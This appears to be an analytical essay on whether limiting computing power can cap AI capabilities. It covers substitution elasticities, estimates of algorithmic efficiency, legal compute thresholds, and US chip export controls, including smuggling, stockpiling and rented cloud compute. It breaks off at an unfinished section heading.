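A student model that learns from a larger one, or a reasoning model that works longer on each question, can reach a given score with less training compute than that score used to require. In both cases, another input has replaced some of the training compute. Such a replacement may weaken a finding of necessity slightly or overturn it, depending on how much of the original input can be replaced.

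### How a substitute moves the ceiling

The ceiling for one input, f₁(x₁), is defined with all other inputs, including any substitutes, at their most favourable levels. A better substitute therefore raises the ceiling and shrinks the empty corner, even though the input itself has not changed.

Suppose an outcome Y depends on two inputs, each running from 0 to 1. If Y = min(x₁, x₂), the scarcer input sets the outcome, as with bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The highest possible outcome for a given x₁ is x₁ itself, so the ceiling is the diagonal of the box and d is 0.5. Raising x₂ above x₁ doesn't raise Y, because spare wheels can't replace a frame.

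If Y = x₁ + x₂, as with electricity from two power stations, a unit of either input replaces a unit of the other. This is the formula from the earlier example of computing power and team skill, where the true ceiling was x₁ + 1 and d was 0.25. But the corner is empty only because x₂ stops at 1. If x₂ could go up to m, the box would be 1 + m high, the empty triangle would still have an area of 0.5, and

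d = 0.5/(1 + m)

which is 0.1 when m is 4 and 0.05 when m is 9. Dul treats every variable as bounded, partly because many properties have a finite range, such as people's height. The bound on a substitute may be nothing more than the amount that factories have made so far.

### The elasticity of substitution

Most pairs of inputs are less extreme than these. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, here with equal weights, is

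Y = [½x₁ʳ + ½x₂ʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 0, this becomes min(x₁, x₂). As σ grows without limit, it becomes the average of the two inputs, so one input can replace the other, as with the two power stations.

A shortage of one input caps output, however much of the other a producer adds, only when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1. With σ = 0.5, for example, output Y always stays below 2x₁, so a producer with only 0.1 of x₁ can never reach an output of 0.2.

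When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(x₁x₂). Output is zero without any x₁, but any positive amount will do with enough x₂. A producer with a tenth as much x₁ can make up for it with ten times as much x₂.

When σ is above 1, a producer can do without x₁. With σ = 2, for example, four units of x₂ alone produce an output of 1.

The table shows the results of applying NCA to this formula, with x₁ ranging from 0 to 1. When x₂ is also capped at 1, an output of 1 requires x₁ to be 1 at every elasticity. The other columns give the results when x₂ can go up to 100.

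| Elasticity (σ) | d when x₂ stops at 1 | d when x₂ stops at 100 | x₁ required for an output of 1 when x₂ stops at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | None |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.005 | None |

While the substitute is scarce, the effect sizes are all between 0.25 and 0.50. An analyst with a few dozen noisy cases could hardly tell an irreplaceable input from one that a producer could drop next year. The difference becomes obvious only once somebody has a lot of the substitute, which may be too late for a government that has built its policy on the finding.

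With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the effect size d stays at 0.33 while the required level falls a hundredfold, because the box it is measured against grows along with the ceiling. This is another reason to track the required level rather than d.

### Could more researchers make up for missing chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research staff and the computing power used for experiments in AI research. If the elasticity is high, a company that loses chips can compensate by hiring more researchers to design its experiments more carefully, but if it is low, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

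The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so the economists could measure how strongly companies shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing power replaceable.

They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that experiments are useful only if they are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models kept growing, so each useful experiment became more expensive. With the number of such experiments as the input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for the frames and wheels.

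So the same 27 observations support both answers. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

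Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But that figure comes from an existing economic model, and the whole range lies below 1, so the paper assumes that the tasks can't fully replace one another.

### The ball bearings of Schweinfurt

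An elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution* recounts how American aircraft bombed the German city of Schweinfurt between August and October 1943. Factories there made half of Germany's ball bearings, which looked like an ideal chokepoint because so much military equipment contained them.

German war production continued. According to *Free exchange* (2024), a column in *The Economist*, manufacturers who had insisted on ball bearings found that simple bearings were good enough for many purposes. Stockpiles covered much of the rest while Germany built replacement plants, and engineers eventually redesigned many military products to work without ball bearings. Sweden also kept exporting bearings, which made up about a tenth of Germany's total supply.

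The economist Mancur Olson concluded from cases like this that no goods are essential, only uses, and that people can generally meet those uses in many ways (summarised in Harrison 2019, *Economic warfare*). In NCA terms, "ball bearings" was too narrow a condition. Some way of reducing friction between moving parts was still necessary, but bombing could not eliminate every way of doing that.

Olson's lesson has limits. The economic historians Harrison and Voth point out that the German economy did eventually crack, although this took the Allies far more time and effort than they had expected. The attack on Schweinfurt was also brief. After heavy losses in October 1943, American bombers did not return in force until February 1944, which gave the Germans months to adapt. A government can enforce an export ban without such a gap. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, told his captors after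 the war that the Allies had bombed the mouth of the stream instead of its source, which was steel. Steel had more uses and fewer substitutes than ball bearings, but there was also much more of it to destroy.

Advanced AI chips matter in training because they carry out the calculations it requires. A developer who can't get them can look for a method that needs fewer calculations or do the same calculations on other chips.

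### How fast does the requirement fall?

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers often combine the two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A product like this has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that training always takes some computing power but no particular amount.

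Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency triples every year. The requirement after t years is 10²⁶/3ᵗ, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four.

A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three sources that estimate the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year. One of the three is Epoch AI, where Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models in 2024 and found that efficiency had grown about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

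The 95% interval around Ho's estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold growth a year, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho explains that analysts need each model's training compute, release date and capability, but developers often don't publish the compute. Ho's statistical model also assumed, falsely, that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting for this, the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

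A simpler method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI risk, did this for many levels of a capability index in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The computing needed fell by a weighted average of about 60 times a year, with a median of 16.

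This method can give badly wrong results with few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, according to estimates Epoch AI used. Comparing only these two models would suggest that efficiency improves fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Once post-training is included, Ho's current guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho writes that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy".

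Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, well short of the factor of 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

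Their low figure leaves out post-training, synthetic data and anything that helps only large models, but it shows that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in selecting text. If so, good data is one of the main substitutes for computing power, and Patel and Han note that developers can filter the same internet only a limited number of times.

Efficiency in running models also affects how much work a developer gets from the chips it has left. Tadepalli combined one estimate of how fast this efficiency improves with three for training efficiency, and arrived at a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The main estimate tracks how much inference compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

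The table shows how much the results depend on the growth rate, again for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. In the last column, each data-centre chip is assumed to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Needed in two years (FLOP) | Needed in four years (FLOP) | Years until one chip could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
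| 3× (the common estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| 10× (Ho's current guess) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 4 |
| 60× (MIRI's average) | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |

The four-year figure in the bottom row is hard to believe, because a single chip could do that much computing in about five hours. A rate measured over a year or two, for levels that somebody has just reached, probably can't continue for four years. But even without that row, the four-year estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

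Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. If efficiency also triples each year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 400 in four years. A hypothetical training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $250,000.

### Do the gains themselves need large computers?

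These projections assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical counterexample of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the most important real improvement works this way. They tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. The gains they found at small scale, including estimates from other papers, came to less than 100-fold.

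They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models, in training runs of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers take as the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, the gain is about 350-fold. Training on more text for a given model size, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, also helps more at larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold overall gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

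If this is right, the usual growth rates depend on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with one unchanged design. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because the gap between the designs widens with scale, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's best methods, that requirement will fall only if somebody improves on them, and a growth rate calculated from 2012 doesn't guarantee that anybody will.

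Small developers would also have gained much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

Restricting computing power might also slow the search for substitutes for it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale, so a developer without a large cluster might discard it.

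*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, its model amounts to

capability = T × min(A, T)

Better algorithms raise capability in proportion until A equals T. After that, they add nothing without more computing. A developer stuck at a given T can never raise capability above T², so withholding chips would impose a cap, as it does when the elasticity is below 1. But the same paper points out that developers with a fixed amount of computing might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

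The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but thin. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. They didn't run experiments on data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho also noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scale. Better data seems a more likely explanation for that year's progress.

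Underestimating how fast the computing requirement will fall is riskier for a government than overestimating it. If the government assumes the requirement will stay the same but it falls tenfold a year, a small group may train a dangerous model within a few years. If it assumes rapid progress and the gains turn out to need large clusters, it will have monitored more computers than necessary.

### How a legal threshold ages

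Several laws use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American state laws, including California's, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as efficiency improves. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP when legislators set the threshold there, and efficiency triples each year, a developer could reach that capability two years later with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the threshold.

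The 2025 models show how large the gap can be. Five of the six peers that set the ceiling line on the Epoch Capabilities Index were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Based on training compute alone, Grok 4 is over both thresholds, while Kimi K2.5 is over neither even though it scored slightly higher. GPT-5 falls between the thresholds if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A growing number of models therefore cross any fixed compute threshold, including some that no longer stand out. The regulator receives extra paperwork on these ordinary large models but isn't automatically notified about efficient small ones.

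Regulators could respond by lowering the compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2024 and recommended periodically revisiting which technologies are controlled. The EU law lets the European Commission change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. But a threshold that kept pace with a yearly tripling would fall from 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four years, and many more companies and universities could by then afford training runs of that size.

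Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, argues that as the threshold falls, inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and that the system probably becomes unworkable once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore concludes that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because the aim would be to stop people from finding the substitute.

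Compute thresholds work better when they are used to watch for new capabilities. If the first developer of a capability usually needs one of the largest training runs of its time, a high threshold will still cover that run. It will mainly miss followers, who may reach the same capability a year or two later with a fraction of the computing.

### Weaker chips and Chinese chips

A developer who can't reduce the number of calculations can spread them over more chips. A weaker chip does the same arithmetic as a better one, only more slowly, so this case is close to that of the two power stations. The table shows how many chips it would take to complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The counts are based on approximate peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic and the assumption that each chip sustains 40% of its peak.

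| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 1,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 2,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 3,700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 20,000 |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which now accounts for most new spending on AI chips in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and reduced its speed to comply with American export rules. The Ascend 910C, designed in China, became Huawei's main AI product in 2025. On these figures, three Ascend chips replace one B200.

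The comparison makes the weaker chips look better than they are. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and a larger group spends more time on this and has more breakdowns. A developer who substitutes weaker chips also needs more networking equipment and more electricity for the same work. That raises the cost considerably but doesn't impose a fixed limit on what the developer can train. For running models, however, the H20 is much better than its computing speed suggests, because it can move data in and out of memory faster than an H100.

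Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage. It credits DeepSeek's low-cost and highly competitive model to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. This is good evidence against the claim that a developer needs the newest American hardware, but much weaker evidence against the need for computing power in general. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what 1,200 H100s can do in 100 days. Chatham House recommends compute thresholds as one layer of a broader policy, but better algorithms would make those less effective too.

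According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM models (the company is also known as Z.ai) have since come within months of the best closed models on tests of cyber skills. A tenfold disadvantage in computing evidently doesn't keep a skilled follower far behind, but this doesn't show whether such a company could get ahead.

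The remaining limit is how many substitute chips a country can make, which is the m in the formula for d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country buys a million advanced chips a year and makes the equivalent of 200,000 itself. A ban that nobody evades cuts its yearly supply from 1.2 million to 200,000. If domestic production doubles every year, it reaches 1.6 million after three years, more than the country had before the ban. The country can then develop any capability that 1.2 million chips a year could produce.

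Being first is harder, because the world's supply of computing power is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 16-fold in three years, while the country in the example would have increased its production only eightfold. It could match what its rivals did three years earlier and still be further behind them in computing power than on the day after the ban.

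## Do controls on chip supply hold against stockpiles, smuggling and rented computing?

In the last example, nobody evaded the ban, and the total included only the chips the country obtained each year. Real buyers often own many chips already, and some get more from smugglers or rent them abroad. Governments also apply many controls to the machines and parts used to make chips, several steps before any computing takes place.

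### How concentrated is each step?

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, which factories turn into processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns. Packaging then joins the processors to fast memory. Data centres install the finished chips, and developers use the computing power to train and run models.

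Akimitsu compares these layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the market shares of the suppliers. A single supplier gives 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
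| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three largest firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest firm, 19% | About 1,150 |

Akimitsu gives only the leading share for two other important steps. One firm supplies about 86% of AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors.

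These figures cover only current sales, so they don't establish that lithography is the best place to restrict the supply chain. ASML sells every new EUV machine, but a chipmaker that already has enough machines needs only parts and servicing. The index also doesn't measure how much a shortage at one step limits the next. Dutch export rules have kept EUV machines out of Chinese factories, which has made China's chips slower and scarcer, but those factories still make AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines.

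### How a limit weakens along a chain

Dul calls a series of such links "chain necessity", and works out how much the first input limits the final outcome. The examples in the book are abstract, but x₁ could be the supply of lithography machines, x₂ the supply of chips and y the capability of the best model, each running from 0 to 1. Each link has a straight ceiling line:

x₂ ≤ a₁ + b₁x₁

y ≤ a₂ + b₂x₂

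Here a₁ is the supply of chips that would be possible without any of the machines, and a₂ is the capability that would be possible without any of the chips. Putting the first line into the second gives

y ≤ (a₂ + b₂a₁) + b₁b₂x₁

The table shows Dul's two numerical examples.

| | Chips (x₂) at most | Capability (y) at most | Capability from machines alone, at most | Effect sizes of the two links | Effect size of the chain |
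|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.4 + 2x₁ | 0.2 + x₂ | 0.6 + 2x₁ | 0.09 and 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Second example | 0.4 + 0.7x₁ | 0.7 + 0.8x₂ | 1.02 + 0.56x₁ | 0.26 and 0.06 | 0 |

In the second example, a complete cut-off of machines still leaves a chip supply of 0.4. The highest capability requires only 0.375, so the cut-off doesn't limit capability, even though each link on its own has an empty corner.

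In the first example, a complete cut-off limits capability to 0.6. If the capability becomes dangerous at 0.5, no control on machines can keep it below that level. If it becomes dangerous at 0.9, the government has to keep the supply of machines below 0.15.

Dul shows that when the ceiling lines lie on or above the diagonal of the box, a chain's effect size is never larger than the smallest effect size among its links. It can shrink to almost nothing as links are added. Suppose, as an invented example, that each quantity in a chain is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and can be at most 0.3 more than the one before. Each link then has an effect size of about 0.25, but a chain of two has 0.08 and a chain of three has 0.005. The route from lithography through chips and computing power to capability also has three links.

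A limit at the start of the chain carries through in full only if every link is as tight as the diagonal, so that half the machines allow at most half the chips, and so on. A near-monopoly at the start gives someone control over x₁, but how much that control limits capability depends on the links between x₁ and capability, which the concentration figures don't measure.

### What the buyer already has

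The condition tested in NCA is whether a developer has chips. An export control stops only new deliveries, so a developer keeps the chips it already has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 advanced chips when its supply is cut off completely, and that 10% of its remaining chips wear out each year. One dangerous capability needs 50,000 chips now, and better algorithms halve that number each year. Reaching the frontier also takes 50,000 chips now, but that number triples each year because the leaders keep building larger systems.

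| Years after the cut-off | Chips left | Needed for the fixed capability | Needed for the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 12,500 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 72,900 | 6,250 | 1,350,000 |

The cut-off never prevents the country from reaching the fixed capability. After three years, it still has almost 12 times as many chips as that capability requires. But within the first year, it can no longer compete at the frontier.

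In general, a need that starts at N chips and is multiplied by g each year overtakes a stock of S chips, of which a share w wears out each year, after

t = ln(S/N) / ln(g/(1 − w))

years, provided that the stock is large enough at first and g is greater than 1 − w. For the frontier in the example, t is about 0.58 years, or seven months. If the need falls faster than the chips wear out, as it does for the fixed capability, the control never binds.

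A control can also delay a capability without preventing it. If the fixed capability needed 400,000 chips at the start, the country would be well short. But the number needed would fall to 100,000 after two years and 50,000 after three, and its remaining stock would be enough after about two years and four months.

Even a small amount of smuggling can maintain a stockpile. If a country has 100,000 chips and 10% wear out each year, smuggling in 10,000 a year replaces the losses indefinitely. The same amount would do little for a country trying to keep up with the frontier in the example, which would be 50,000 chips short after one year instead of 60,000.

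Cutting off the chip supply works best before anyone has enough chips to build dangerous AI. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, reasoning that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They suggest this could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without controls on existing chips or restrictions on research.

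That seems optimistic unless algorithms improve slowly. Suppose that a capability needs 100 times the world's present stock of chips and 10% of them wear out each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the remaining chips will be enough in less than five years. At the lowest estimate in the previous section, 1.57-fold a year, they will be enough in about 13 years. A delay of 20 years would require efficiency to grow by less than about 40% a year. Nobody knows whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow algorithmic progress that much.

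Limiting the existing stock of chips takes other tools. Barnett and colleagues list tracking chips, inspecting data centres and monitoring what the chips do. They judge that governments could already track shipments and inspect data centres, but that the technology for chips to report their own location securely is still immature.

### Four years of changing rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes these restrictions as tightening over the long term, "albeit in fits and starts". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

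| Date | Change | Effect on supply to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement extends to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
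| November 2025 | BIS suspends for a year a rule on affiliates of listed companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule covers remote access through foreign data centres | Tighter |

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left some companies unsure which older rules still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to make clear that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad.

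The January 2026 change may have mattered most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that officials would refuse the covered chip sales to China with case-by-case review. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new policy could permit exports of up to one million chips. The estimate doesn't measure how many chips China received.

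A government can weaken its chip controls faster by permitting exports than smugglers can by evading them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing supplies, so a million H200s would be about a million "H100-equivalents". That is more than the central estimate for all the chips smugglers brought into China through 2025.

### Buying before the rules change

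Companies can also buy chips while sales are still legal. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, a year before the first controls. In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US had banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, but the ban did not prevent the training run.

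Companies can stockpile more easily when they have advance warning of controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung because they expected American restrictions. The United States imposed the restrictions that December.

The November 2026 rule gave buyers less time to stockpile. The Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", a form that lets an agency skip much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department published the rule and put it into force on 19 November, and is taking public comments afterwards. The rule allowed 30 days for qualifying shipments already on their way. The short notice limits stockpiling between announcement and enforcement, but it can't remove chips that buyers collected over the previous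 four years.

### How many chips did smugglers deliver?

No one has a count of smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from court cases, investigative reporting and trade statistics. A 2025 study by CNAS, a think tank in Washington, modelled smuggling during 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through 2025.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
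| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) |

Known smuggling cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of the chips in China at the low end of the estimated range, about a third at the central estimate and more than half at the high end. This uncertainty about the scale of smuggling makes it hard to judge how well the controls work.

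Trade statistics also provide some evidence of smuggling, but they are difficult to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a much larger gap between China and Taiwan. The value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so goods that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. Such differences are normal in trade data, and many of the servers contain ordinary processors that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence than the gap,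 because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. The 1.1 million figure is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

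Better records of legitimate trade would help officials only to a point. Cen and colleagues have mapped about 9,700 organisations in the AI supply chain from more than 13,000 public documents, but they note that public documents omit private deals. Such a map would therefore miss secret resales.

The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government considers chips sold there unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

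### Renting instead of owning

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips in China and those that Chinese companies use remotely. It estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of these are Chinese-made chips and rented foreign ones, while legal purchases and smuggled chips make up smaller shares.

The supply of rentable computing is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading American chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. This figure counts everything that anybody could in principle rent, so it doesn't measure how much China has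 rented.

The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they face future export restrictions.

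"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, that many chips would take about 160 days to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. The threshold therefore restricts work at the frontier much more than training at the level of late 2025.

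Rented computing is also easier to cut off than owned chips. A cloud company can end a customer's access in a day, while a smuggled chip keeps working for years after the smuggling stops. A government that wants to keep the power to withhold computing may therefore be better off if a rival rents chips instead of owning them. Ending access would still leave the rival with the models it had already trained.

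Nanos and colleagues report that the supply chain reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's figures, puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. But Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule still allows Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

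None of these rules is aimed at small groups. A training run like Kimi K2.5's would take about 1,700 chips for 100 days, or 0.02% of the 9 million available to rent. A group outside the restricted countries could rent that many legally if it had the money. Stopping such a group would depend on cloud companies screening their customers.

### Memory as a tighter limit

An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and feeds it data. Three companies supply almost all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The US restricted sales of the memory to China in December 2024.

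China can probably make more processors than it can pair with memory, so memory now limits its output of finished AI chips. An extra lithography machine would then not raise that output until the memory supply grew. Likewise, when NCA finds several ceilings, the lowest one limits the outcome, and relaxing a different condition doesn't help.

The memory shortage may not last. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the ban, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce the banned type itself. If it succeeds, another part of the supply chain will become the limit.

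### Did the controls slow China down?

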